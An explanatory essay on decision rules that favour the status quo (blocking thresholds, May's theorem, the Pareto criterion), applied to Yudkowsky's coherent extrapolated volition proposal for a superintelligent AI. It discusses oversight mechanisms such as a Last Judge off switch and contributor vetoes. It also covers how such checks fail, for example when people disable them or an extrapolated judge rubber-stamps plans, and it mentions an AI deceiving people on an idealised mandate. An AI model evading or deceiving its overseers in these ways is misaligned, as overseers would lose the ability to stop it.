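# Rules that make blocking easier than acting, and the advantage they give the status quo

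## Thresholds, blocking groups and the status quo

A decision rule sets how much agreement a group needs before it can act. Under simple majority rule, a proposal passes when more people vote for it than against it. Many bodies require more. An amendment to the United States Constitution needs the consent of three-quarters of the states, and a UN Security Council resolution on any substantive matter fails if one of the five permanent members votes no. Such rules make proposals easier to block than to adopt, which gives the status quo an advantage. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether that advantage protects people or merely entrenches existing arrangements. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do, deliberately adopts the same asymmetry.

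The *threshold* is the number or share of supporters a proposal needs to pass. A *blocking group* is a group that can stop a proposal everyone else supports, either because it is large enough or because it has a special right to do so. The *status quo* is the law or state of affairs in force when someone makes the proposal.

### How large a blocking group must be

Take a body of n voters in which a proposal needs q votes. The proposal fails if it has q − 1 supporters or fewer, which happens once n − (q − 1) voters withhold their support. The smallest blocking group therefore has n − q + 1 members. For a body of 100 voters:

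| Threshold | Smallest blocking group | Groups that can block but cannot pass anything |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | exactly 50 members |
| 67 | 34 | 34 to 66 members |
| 100 | 1 | 1 to 99 members |

The first two columns always add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold by one vote shrinks the blocking group by one. The United States Senate has 100 members and needs 60 of them to end debate on most bills, so 41 senators can keep a bill from a final vote. A constitutional amendment needs ratification by three-quarters of the fifty states, which means 38, so 13 states can stop one.

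Groups in the last column can block any proposal but cannot pass one on their own. With a threshold of 51, only a group of exactly half the body is in this position. With a threshold of 67, any group between about a third and about two-thirds of the body is in it. Game theorists reserve the term "blocking coalition" for this case, where neither the group nor everyone outside it has enough votes to win. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) points out that this can arise when a decision requires a supermajority, meaning a threshold above a bare majority.

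The count understates the blockers' advantage because supporters have to agree on a single text, while opponents only have to agree that they do not want it. If 17 members think a budget is too large and another 17 think it is too small, they can defeat it under a threshold of 67, even though they could not agree on a budget themselves.

A threshold's effect also depends on whether it is a share of all members or only of those present. The Senate's 60 votes are a share of all its members, so an absent senator helps the blockers as much as one who votes no. Treaties need two-thirds of the senators present. If only 80 attend, 54 votes can approve a treaty and 27 can block it. The table above assumes a fixed share of everyone entitled to vote.

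### Blocking by number and blocking by name

A threshold of 67 votes out of 100 lets any 34 people block a proposal, while other rules give blocking power to particular people. *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016) defines a voter as having a *veto* if that voter belongs to every group able to pass a proposal. Under a threshold of 67, nobody has a veto in this sense, because any 67 other people can pass a proposal without them. Only a threshold of 100, which requires unanimity, gives every voter a veto.

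A named veto does not need such an extreme threshold. Suppose a committee of nine passes proposals by five votes, which must include the chair's. The chair can block any proposal alone, while blocking something the chair wants takes five of the other eight members. Weighted votes can create the same rule without stating the veto. If the chair has five votes, every other member has one, and the threshold is nine, exactly the same groups win and lose. The eight ordinary members have only eight votes together, so they cannot pass anything without the chair.

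Opponents who need a set number of votes to block a proposal must assemble a blocking group again for each issue, and someone who joins them on taxes may not join them on defence. A veto holder named in the rule can block alone on every issue the rule covers.

### The default: what happens when nothing passes

So far we have assumed that things stay as they are when a proposal fails. That is common, but the threshold does not require it. Somebody also has to specify the *default*, which is what happens if the group reaches no decision.

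Bruenig (2013), in *Adventures in consensus*, describes an Occupy protest camp that worked by unanimous consent. Someone proposed a ban on smoking inside the camp, and the smokers blocked it. But as Bruenig notes, nobody had ever passed a proposal to allow smoking either, and others would have blocked one. The consent rule therefore could not settle whether smoking was allowed. That depended on a further rule about what holds in the absence of a decision, which went unstated in the camp.

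Smoking in the camp is one case of a general problem. It is either allowed or not, and either way someone has not agreed. *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (Rae 1975) concludes from the structure of such choices that a universal right of consent is logically unattainable, since inaction is also a policy. Even a body that requires everyone's consent for change cannot guarantee that everyone consents to the outcome.

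In public budgeting, the default can be far from the status quo. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, studied votes in which one body proposes a level of spending and voters accept or reject it. The outcome after a rejection, which they call the status quo or fall-back position, is generally set by law and outside the proposer's control. Their examples are zero spending and last year's spending, but only last year's spending is the status quo in the sense used here.

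Whether rejection means a budget of zero or last year's budget changes what voters will accept, even if the voting threshold stays the same. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejection means zero, that voter is no worse off with any budget up to 200, so a proposer who wants a large budget can ask for nearly that much. If rejection means last year's 90, the limit falls to 110.

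Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its operating levy often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's dollar amount. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to use the threat of very low spending to win approval for relatively large budgets. In this case, making the status quo the default gave more power to the voters who could reject a budget.

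National governments differ in the same way. If the United States Congress passes no budget, the next year's budget is zero, whereas in most countries it reverts to last year's or to another level that keeps the government open, according to Good Authority's *Why Belgium, Colombia, and other countries don't experience government shutdowns*. South Korea puts into effect a provisional budget modeled on the previous year's. In the United Kingdom, failure to pass a budget can lead to a vote of no confidence and then an election, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *A brief history of US government shutdowns*. The default there is therefore closer to a change of decision-makers than to any level of spending.

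Clark Kerr, president of the University of California, is credited with the line "The status quo is the only solution that cannot be vetoed." This is true only where the status quo continues if no proposal passes. In Oregon before 1987, for example, voters could veto last year's school budget by refusing to renew it.

The effects of a law may change even when the default is to leave its text alone. A minimum wage set as a fixed sum of money loses value every year that prices rise, so opponents who can block any increase will see it shrink without having to win a vote to cut it.

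### May's theorem

It is tempting to call supermajority rules biased and leave it there. A result in social choice theory, the formal study of how groups turn individual votes into decisions, makes the charge exact. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options, where each person may favour one or the other or be indifferent. He showed that simple majority is the only rule that always gives a definite result (a tie counts as one) and also meets three conditions:

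- *Anonymity*: it treats voters alike. If two people exchange votes, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality*: it treats the options alike. If every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: it responds to every changed vote. If the result is a tie and one person moves towards an option, that option wins, and further support never hurts it.

To prove this, suppose the votes split evenly and the rule picks the first option. If everyone switches sides, neutrality requires the rule to pick the second option. But the count is still even, and an anonymous rule can depend only on the count, so it must still pick the first. This is a contradiction, so an even split must give a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for the first option breaks the tie in its favour, and each additional vote keeps it winning. The rule is therefore simple majority, under which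 any lead wins.

Every rule other than simple majority breaks at least one of May's conditions. *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen 2009), a set of slides on May's paper, gives an example for each. A rule that counts one person's vote twice fails anonymity. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority for one of the options fails neutrality. A rule that declares a tie unless everybody agrees fails positive responsiveness, because the result is still a tie after a shift from 60–40 to 61–39.

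The committee with the powerful chair fails both anonymity and neutrality. It fails neutrality because the chair alone can block a proposal but cannot pass one. An ordinary supermajority rule satisfies anonymity but not neutrality. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* gives the example of a three-fifths requirement for new spending. Each legislator has one equal vote, but a bare majority can block the spending and cannot approve it.

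In *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (2021), Michael Munger and Georg Vanberg describe five voters under a two-thirds rule, so a reform needs four votes to pass. If three voters prefer the reform and two prefer the status quo, the status quo stays. If all five reverse their preferences, so that three prefer the status quo and two prefer the reform, the status quo stays again. Under a neutral rule, reversing everyone's preferences would have reversed the outcome.

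This failure comes in degrees. Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *A Note on Qualified Majority Voting Rules*, defines a weaker condition, *q*-neutrality, under which reversing everyone's preferences reverses the result exactly when at least q voters strictly prefer one of the options. He proves that for any threshold q above half the voters, the qualified majority rule with that threshold is the only kind of rule that satisfies this condition together with anonymity and a mild form of responsiveness. Take 100 voters, none of them indifferent, and a threshold of 67. If they split 70–30, reversing their preferences reverses the result. If they split 60–40, it doesn't, because neither side reaches 67 and the status quo wins both times. The rule treats the options unequally whenever both sides have between 34 and 66 voters, which is the range in the last column of the table above. With a threshold of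 51, this happens only at 50–50, and with a threshold of 100, it happens unless the voters are unanimous.

May's result applies only to votes between two options. With three or more, as Kenneth Arrow pointed out, other methods such as plurality voting also meet the conditions. This limit matters little for a vote on one proposal against the status quo. Requiring a supermajority for either option to win doesn't remove the bias in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* classes such symmetrical rules as failures of positive responsiveness rather than neutrality. When neither side reaches the threshold, the formal result is a tie, but the status quo continues, so in a camp where people are already smoking, they can keep smoking.

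A supermajority rule favours the status quo even if no voter is attached to it. This effect is separate from people's own well-known bias towards existing arrangements. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students hypothetical choices, sometimes with all options on an equal footing and sometimes with one as the existing arrangement. The students disproportionately stuck with the existing arrangement. Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated that if two newcomers would split an election evenly, one of them would win it 59 to 41 as the incumbent.

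### Reasons for treating the options unequally

Breaking neutrality may sometimes be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the presumption of innocence. If convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, a jury should not treat the two verdicts alike.

Hermida-Rivera suggests a reason that would apply to legislatures in general. When neither side has many strict supporters, legislators are probably unsure which option is better, and they should perhaps keep the status quo to avoid a risky and potentially costly reform. This seems right for some decisions, but it assumes that a close vote reflects doubt, and that a mistaken reform does more harm, or is harder to undo, than a mistaken refusal to act. The first assumption can fail because a 60–40 split can equally come from 60 people who are certain they would gain and 40 who are certain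 they would lose. The second is plausible for rewriting a constitution but much less so for responding to an epidemic.

Munger and Vanberg set out two complaints that critics make about supermajority rules, then answer them. The first is that the rules are not neutral. The second is that they give people who happen to like the existing arrangement excessive power over everyone else. This second complaint can hold even when a rule is anonymous, because anonymity only guarantees that a vote counts the same whoever casts it. Under a two-thirds rule, a vote against change counts for about twice as much as a vote for it, and if the same people benefit from the status quo year after year, they will cast the heavier votes.

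Munger and Vanberg defend James Buchanan, the economist who wanted constitutional change to require unanimity. They argue that anyone who objects to the privileged position of the status quo must explain how to judge whether the status quo, or a change to it, is legitimate. Buchanan doubted that any such standard exists apart from people's agreement. The demand is fair, since "a majority wants it" is also a standard that needs defending. But hardly any existing constitution began with everyone's consent, so a standard of agreement makes the status quo no more legitimate than the reform. It does give a reason to be wary of imposing changes on people who object, and that reason has to be weighed against what other people suffer while the change waits.

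## How coherent extrapolated volition makes no easier than yes

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also makes blocking easier than acting, but it counts people's predicted wishes instead of their votes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent AI should do if its programmers could give it any goal. He did not trust anyone, himself included, to write down the right moral principles for it, so he proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

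A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, had thought longer and had become more like the person they wish to be. Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so anyone who knows this and wants to help him has a reason to give him that box instead. The AI would make far longer inferences of this kind about everyone alive, including how people would change one another's minds, and would act where the results agree.

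The paper contains no algorithm, and Yudkowsky called some of its central quantities ad hoc. It gives principles for a decision rule, so we can check whether the principles are consistent with each other, but we can't work out which decisions the rule would produce.

### What counts as agreement

Yudkowsky defined *coherence* as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Agreement counts for more when people feel strongly or have a settled philosophy behind their wish, and opposition counts for less when it is confused. He added that it should be easier to break up such an agreement than to form one.

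In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. If each side's force were its size times its intensity, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much to win. By comparison, when 100 voters have one vote each, ten can block a proposal only if it needs at least 91 votes, and then any ten can block it, even if they hardly care. May's theorem doesn't cover Yudkowsky's rule, because it assumes ballots that record which option a voter prefers but not how strongly.

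A passionate minority can stop an action but cannot order one, because the AI acts only when many people agree. Counting intensity does not by itself favour no over yes. If a passionate 10% could also impose something on a mildly reluctant 60%, the rule would treat the two options alike.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, applies this to animals. Hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world run by a helpful superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be enough to prevent it. The page uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of a parliament in which each view has limited influence and uses it on the issues it cares about most. This protects animals only if the majority doesn't care much about being able to hurt them. The page also considers a humanity in which 90% would still want, even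 after full reflection, to own artificial people and hurt them, and would enjoy it enough to outweigh even the strong objections of the other 10%. A rule that weighs the intensity of preferences would allow this, even though the objectors could prevent it under a rule that let any tenth of humanity block.

### Muddle, spread and distance

An AI that extrapolates people's wishes is guessing, and some guesses are worse than others. Yudkowsky described three ways for an extrapolated wish to be unreliable:

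- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you give someone a banana, they don't want it, and if you don't give them one, they complain.
- *Spread* is unpredictability. There may be a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, with no way of narrowing it down.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. At medium distance, he would need a long education before he saw the point. At long distance, he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

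All three weaken a wish, and Yudkowsky wanted them to weaken a wish to do something faster than a wish to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. He thought this might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but was probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

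This difference reflects what we can sensibly take on trust. People who know far more than we do may see that we are about to do something we will regret, and their warning is worth hearing even if we can't follow the reasoning. Yudkowsky wanted a much higher standard for obeying a positive instruction that nobody alive can understand. That seems right when heeding a mistaken warning would rule out only one option among many, while obeying a mistaken instruction could commit everyone to something pointless.

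Yudkowsky gave no formula, so this toy calculation uses made-up numbers. Suppose 80% of extrapolated people share a wish, and that with each step of distance a yes loses half its force while a no loses a fifth.

| Steps of distance | Force of "do this" | Force of "don't do that" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 64% |
| 2 | 20% | 51% |
| 3 | 10% | 41% |
| 4 | 5% | 33% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 26% |

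If the AI needs a force of 30% to do anything, this wish can make it act from a distance of one step and can stop it from a distance of four. Even a unanimous wish could not make it act from two steps away, since half of a half is 25%. The advantage of a no over a yes grows by a factor of 1.6 with each step and reaches about 110 to 1 after ten. At that distance, the number of people who agree matters far less than the two rates of decay, which somebody has to choose before the AI asks humanity anything.

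A no on behalf of our distant selves can be quite demanding for the people it binds. In the cheesecake example, a strict ban on destroying cheesecakes would stop present-day people from enjoying them, because eating a cheesecake destroys it.

### Preventing something and requiring its opposite

Anyone can reword a positive demand as a prohibition. "Keep every cheesecake intact" and "prevent the destruction of cheesecakes" describe the same futures. If the AI accepted wishes more readily when they were worded as prohibitions, everyone would word theirs that way.

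Yudkowsky's rule depends on what share of possible futures people want to rule out or bring about, not on wording. Ruling out a narrow set of futures should take little consensus, and steering humanity into a narrow set should take a lot. The narrower the set, the more these two requirements differ.

Information theory can quantify this asymmetry, though Yudkowsky did not use it for this purpose. Narrowing the possible futures to a share *p* of what they were takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, where one bit is the influence needed to halve them. If a set of outcomes makes up 5% of all futures, steering into it takes 4.3 bits, while avoiding it takes only 0.07 bits because the other 95% remain open. If the set makes up half of all futures, steering into it and avoiding it each take one bit. At 95%, the figures reverse, and prevention requires the larger mandate. For example, "Let nobody die of disease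 again" is worded as a prohibition, but it rules out nearly every future we would otherwise expect.

This answers the objection about wording only if we can measure the size of a slice, and the paper gives no way to do that. One possible measure is how probable the futures in a slice are if the AI does nothing. The widest slices would then be those that continue present trends, so leaving them would take the most agreement and the status quo would regain its advantage. Yudkowsky described ageing as a background rule of nature and as the opposite of what he would choose. On this measure, the AI would need very broad agreement to end ageing but none to let it continue.

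Another possible measure is to list the different kinds of future and count each kind once. The result then depends on who writes the list, because an author who splits "people go on ageing" into a hundred kinds counts it a hundred times instead of once. So the choice of measure can settle a question before anyone's wishes are considered.

Narrow vetoes also add up. If twenty minorities each veto 5% of possible futures, with no overlap, no futures remain. If the vetoes overlapped at random, about 36% would remain. Minorities with quite different fears are therefore more dangerous to the scheme than minorities who fear roughly the same things.

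A possible repair is to measure each veto against the futures that are still open. The first veto then removes a twentieth of them and still takes little influence. The nineteenth removes one of the last two slices, which takes a full bit, and no finite amount of influence could secure the twentieth. This guarantees that some future survives, but it also makes the result depend on the order of the objections, because the first minority to object needs little influence to block and the last cannot block at all.

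Without such a repair, people still get one of the twenty futures. Rae's point that inaction is also a policy applies here, because if the AI does nothing, people get a future that some minority tried to rule out. Yudkowsky did specify a default for cases in which humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. The AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

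### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

Yudkowsky partly withdrew the asymmetry in the same paper. Two days after writing the first version, he realised that he was confusing two jobs. One is to be an *initial dynamic*, the first procedure the AI runs, meant to find out what people would want built in its place. The other is to be a "Nice Place to Live", his term for a set of arrangements that people might want to live under for a long time.

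Caution about saying yes suits a place to live better than it suits a first procedure. If replacing the first procedure takes very broad agreement, whatever the programmers happened to write stays in force through inertia. Yudkowsky had come to think that a strong enough win should be able to rewrite the procedure completely, without a political compromise. He was happy to require compromise over rules but not over meta-rules, the rules for making and changing rules. A requirement to compromise is itself a meta-rule, and a group that must compromise on how to remove it will almost never do so.

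Yudkowsky therefore moved the principles about coherence and influence out of the initial dynamic and into the description of a place to live. They could return to the initial dynamic only if they neither slowed it down nor required "unrealistic unanimity" to move to better meta-rules. He left the original passage in the paper to show that he was still working on the problem.

Buchanan's demand for unanimity on constitutional change is nearly the opposite, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. He judged legitimacy by whether people agreed, and a handful of programmers would write the first draft of a superintelligence's instructions without anyone else's agreement. Protecting that draft with a unanimity rule would give the programmers' choices a status nobody had agreed to.

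But lowering the bar creates a risk. Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. The principle that strong opposition counters agreement ought to prevent this, since people would object to few things more strongly. But it no longer protects them once a large enough majority can rewrite the procedure. The paper names no exact threshold, but in one answer Yudkowsky suggested that a well-supported estimate of between 78% and 82% agreement might be enough to write the successor, a range that includes the 80% majority he was worried about.

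A reader worried that nothing in the procedure ruled out such a vote. Yudkowsky replied that he would not write in a bill of rights to prevent it, because if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong, and because imposing his own list would amount to taking over the world. He guessed that the successor would contain a bill of rights anyway, but the 20% would depend on the 80% choosing to include one.

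Yudkowsky also considered giving every individual their own extrapolated wish, which would come close to a personal veto over everything that affects them. He rejected this as a starting point because people would have no collective means of changing how their separate wishes interact, whereas a collective procedure would let them choose an individual one later. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a 2011 forum post, explains that any rewriting of the individual procedure would violate some person's individual volition. Yudkowsky gave the example of an infant, whom nearly everyone would want to grow into a human adult. The infant's mind at six months may not contain that wish, and under a purely individual procedure no one else's wish would count.

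The withdrawal was only partial. In answer to another question, Yudkowsky said he would accept an instruction to extrapolate until people's medium-distance wishes agree with one another and do not conflict with "long-distance vetoes". That instruction would still let our incomprehensible future selves block an action, though not demand one.

### The past's veto and the Last Judge

Giving our distant selves a veto raises the question of whether we should also have one over them. The programmers could review the AI's planned actions and stop it if they disliked them. Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thought most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He considered it guaranteed that something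 about even a very good future would horrify us, just as our world would horrify people from the eighteenth century.

Horror at the result is therefore weak evidence that the procedure has failed, but it is still some evidence, because a broken procedure would also produce horrifying results. Arbital illustrates this with ancient Greeks who build such an AI. They may cancel a good future if they look at its plan and find no glorious deaths in battle, but if they refuse to look, a programming mistake may turn their world into paperclips.

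Yudkowsky's tentative answer was to allow a check that can stop the AI but cannot correct it. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers might appoint a *Last Judge*, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome and returns a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off after a 0, so that the programmers learn nothing about what the judge saw and can't use the judge's reasons to adjust the next version to their own taste.

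Vetoing is harder to distinguish from choosing if people can use the off switch more than once. Someone who rejects designs until they like one has in effect chosen among them. Yudkowsky therefore proposed a limit of about three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Looking through sixteen designs would give four bits, which he regarded as a sign of incompetence. Unlimited vetoes would let their holder pick the future almost as freely as a dictator, provided somebody kept making new proposals.

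Yudkowsky also wrote that until the final launch one can always say no, and humanity will be no worse off than before. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the same paper predicted that careless AI projects would destroy the human species if nobody did better first. If he was right, saying no would leave humanity facing that danger. A judge who considers only the proposed outcome, and not what is likely to happen without it, will stop the AI too often.

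Arbital adds a check for the case in which 90% of humanity turns out to be irredeemably selfish. It gives a veto to the people who contributed to building the AI:

1. The AI extrapolates the volition of everyone alive and arrives at a plan.
2. It extrapolates the contributors separately, weighted by how much they contributed. They vote yes or no on the plan and cannot amend it.
3. If they vote yes, the AI carries out the plan.
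4. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would act alone and ignore other people's welfare.
5. The contributors vote yes or no on this fallback. After a yes, the AI carries it out. After a no, it shuts down safely and people reconsider what to do.

A fallback normally changes how people vote. In Romer and Rosenthal's work on school budgets, what voters would accept depended on what followed a rejection. Contributors to coherent extrapolated volition might likewise reject an acceptable first plan because they preferred the fallback. Arbital proposes deleting such thoughts from the extrapolated contributors, which no real legislature could do to its members, so that their vote shows only whether the plan is too horrible to allow.

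The check gives named people the power to block, so it fails May's condition of anonymity. Arbital defends it on the ground that fairness does not oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. That is a better argument for a right to refuse than for weighting the refusal by contribution, since people who contributed nothing will also have to live under the AI. A commenter on the page instead objects to equal weights, arguing that they are a strange choice if the aim is to keep people from fighting over AI, because they greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved. The commenter also asks whether a newly appointed world dictator who wanted to be fair should share all resources equally or leave them where they are. People could justifiably object to either, and leaving things alone is not especially neutral.

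A stop button also fails if nobody presses it when they should. Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, considered a version that gives the veto to an extrapolated person rather than an ordinary one. The switch might malfunction. Reckless people who are sure of their goal might remove it. Careful people might disable it after it stopped the launch several times, because they suspected a false alarm and feared a rival would launch something worse.

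Yudkowsky's judge has to say yes before anything happens. This requirement protects against a switch that fails to respond, but not against Cederborg's less obvious case, in which the extrapolation goes wrong and produces something that is not quite the original person. This being understands that it isn't human and feels uncomfortable about overruling humans, so it approves whatever they propose. The original person would not have felt that way, but he doesn't understand what is wrong with the plan, so he raises no alarm either. The AI detects no problem, because these same procedures define its goal.

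Cederborg did not oppose off switches. He compared them to seat belts, which help a sensible driver but endanger one who thinks they prevent all harm. A check that catches technical failures could even do harm if it helped people succeed in building an AI with a terrible goal.

The prospect of a veto can also make people hurry. In the comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a January 2025 post, Cederborg described a world in which launching a sovereign AI requires a UN Security Council resolution. The five permanent members agree on a design but want more time to look for hidden flaws. If a new political movement won power in one of the five countries, it could block the launch indefinitely, so the current governments have a reason to launch before they finish checking.

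### How much consensus is enough?

In a forum debate about CEV, one participant argued that if the AI requires too much consensus, a minority who believe that death is good for people could keep everyone from living longer, but if it requires too little, 99% of people could agree to kill the remaining 1% and the AI would not object. The participant added that a single threshold could lead to both mistakes on different questions.

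The person on the other side accepted that these risks exist but expected people to agree strongly on values that would reduce them, above all non-interference. More people could accept a rule against interfering with others than could accept radical life extension for all, and the rule would let those who want longer lives have them. This is a good reply to the first half of the dilemma because it separates what people want for themselves from what they want for everyone, which removes the minority's reason to block.

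It does less for the second half, because it assumes that the 99% would come to believe in non-interference. The objector estimated that tens of percent of the world's population currently do not, including believers who want to convert others by force and people who want to keep women or minorities in subjection. Their views might change under extrapolation, but the objector distrusted predictions that other people would, on reflection, come to share one's own opinions. If we were confident that everyone's volition contains a rule against interference, we could write the rule into the AI directly and make the extrapolation easier.

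Requiring overwhelming consensus before an AI acts protects a minority from the AI but not from other people. A related exchange considered a case where 80% of people want to kill the other 20% for their resources. With no consensus for or against the killing, the AI would neither help nor intervene, and the 80% could go ahead by themselves. The reply was that hardly anyone would still want such a thing after extrapolation. Yudkowsky's lower bar for preventing things might save the 20%, but only if their strong objection to being killed outweighs the larger group's objection to the AI interfering.

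How serious this is depends on what people would want after extrapolation. One forum post gives an optimistic answer in its title, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. Under another, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a commenter guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy even when they are under no pressure, which would be some 80 million people. A 90% threshold could easily be met without them, but a unanimity rule would give each of them a veto. Neither post settles the matter, since nobody has extrapolated a volition.

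Two papers would rely less on consensus. *Position* (2026) proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that not even humanity's extrapolated wishes may override. An AI that followed CEV would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, but the floor would forbid this. The paper defends these four requirements by arguing that almost any set of goals needs them, which is a more modest claim than would be needed to defend Yudkowsky's imagined list of ten rights. But a rule that no majority can change gives the status quo the strongest possible protection, so an error in the floor would be very hard to remove. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims for many actors who pursue different human goals, so it doesn't need a single mandate from humanity. It also doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent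 endpoint.

CEV cannot set its own threshold for how much agreement is enough, because the AI needs that threshold before it can run the procedure for the first time. Cederborg made the general point in the 2025 discussion that any such proposal must include a way of handling disagreement among people who also disagree about how to handle disagreement. A more capable AI would not solve this problem, because it can only apply the definition its designers gave it.

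Some participants wanted to make agreement easier by asking fewer people. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* suggests starting from a small and fairly similar group, such as winners of the scientific Nobel Prizes, whose wishes would contain less muddle and spread. This raises coherence by leaving out people who might object. The paper defends the exclusion by arguing that including everyone guarantees little, because the plan will be friendly to every person only if it is so sensitive to individual objections that the AI does nothing, or almost nothing.

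A commenter on the same post described what that would look like. The AI would shut down rather than do anything worse than neutral from any perspective, and the commenter thought it would probably be safe and probably useless. The commenter also thought that giving everyone a veto and making the AI negotiate with them would be "pretty safe, but also nearly useless".

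## What unanimity has to do with the Pareto criterion

Giving everyone a veto is attractive because it seems to let through only changes that hurt nobody. Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement*, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A state is *Pareto-optimal* if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. The Pareto criterion is different from the unanimity rule, though the two are easily confused. The criterion ranks state X above state Y if moving from Y to X would be a Pareto improvement. The unanimity rule is a procedure under which a proposal passes only if nobody entitled to vote objects.

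An observer who knew how everyone would fare under X and under Y could apply the Pareto criterion without knowing which of the two already existed. A vote, however, needs an outcome that takes effect if the proposal fails. The advantage of the status quo therefore comes from the voting procedure rather than the criterion.

Economists adopted the Pareto criterion because it avoids comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, recounts how Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them in the 1930s that such comparisons had no scientific basis. From the 1940s, the "new welfare economics" used the Pareto criterion as its only test of social improvement. The test cannot be used to decide whether a change is an improvement if it helps some people and hurts others, as most policies do, and Sen points out that it ignores distribution.

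### What a unanimous vote guarantees

Suppose everyone affected by a proposal has a vote, understands what the proposal would do to them, and objects exactly when they would lose by it. If nobody objects, nobody loses, so any proposal that passes under a unanimity rule is either a Pareto improvement on the status quo or makes no difference to anyone.

Each of these assumptions can fail. Three landowners can unanimously agree to drain their waste onto the land of a fourth who has no vote, and people can agree to something that turns out badly for them. Someone may also vote for a change that costs them money because they care about the people it helps. That change makes the voter worse off if being better off means having more, but not if it means getting what you prefer. Economists usually go by preferences, so they wouldn't count this voter as worse off.

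Even if all the assumptions hold, a group that requires unanimity may not make every Pareto improvement, because somebody has to think of the change and everyone has to agree on one version of it. Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) gives the example of a tax on a single commodity. Under the usual assumptions, removing the tax and suitably redistributing income would make everyone better off. But many different redistributions would do this, and Arrow noted that society needs a criterion for choosing among them before it can make any change. Under unanimity, people who prefer every one of these versions to the existing tax can still block one another's favourites.

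If the status quo is Pareto-optimal, a group that decides by unanimity can't leave it, however unequal it is. Any change that helps one person hurts another, who objects.

### A reform that one person blocks

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla vote under a unanimity rule, and these figures show how much money each would have:

| State | Ann | Ben | Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
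| Reform | 9 | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| Reform, with Ben and Carla each paying Ann 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 21 |

The reform costs Ann 1 and gives the other two 5 each, so Ann blocks it. If Ben and Carla each pay her 1, all three do better than under the status quo and the package can pass. Even if four-fifths of the money were lost in the transfer, Ben and Carla could pay 4 each and Ann would receive 1.6. The result would be (10.6, 2, 2), which is still better for everyone than the status quo of (10, 1, 1). The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell wanted to build such compensation into how people share the taxes for each project.

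In the late 1930s, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test, which a change passes if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. The reform passes this test without any payment to Ann. Ann is the richest of the three, but the test would also approve a move from (1, 10, 10) to (0, 15, 15), which takes everything from the poorest. A unanimity rule forces the winners to pay the compensation.

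Now suppose Ben and Carla can't pay Ann. The figures might be years of healthy life under two ways of sharing out a medicine. Ben and Carla can't give Ann any of their years, and they may have nothing else she wants. Or the three might be legislators, and the law might forbid paying for a vote. Only (10, 1, 1) and (9, 6, 6) are then available, so the status quo is Pareto-optimal, though it wasn't when money could change hands. A unanimity rule will keep it permanently, even if the reform would give Ben and Carla 600 each instead of 6.

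The reformed state is Pareto-optimal too. If the three had started at (9, 6, 6), Ben or Carla could have blocked a move to (10, 1, 1).

### The starting point selects the outcome

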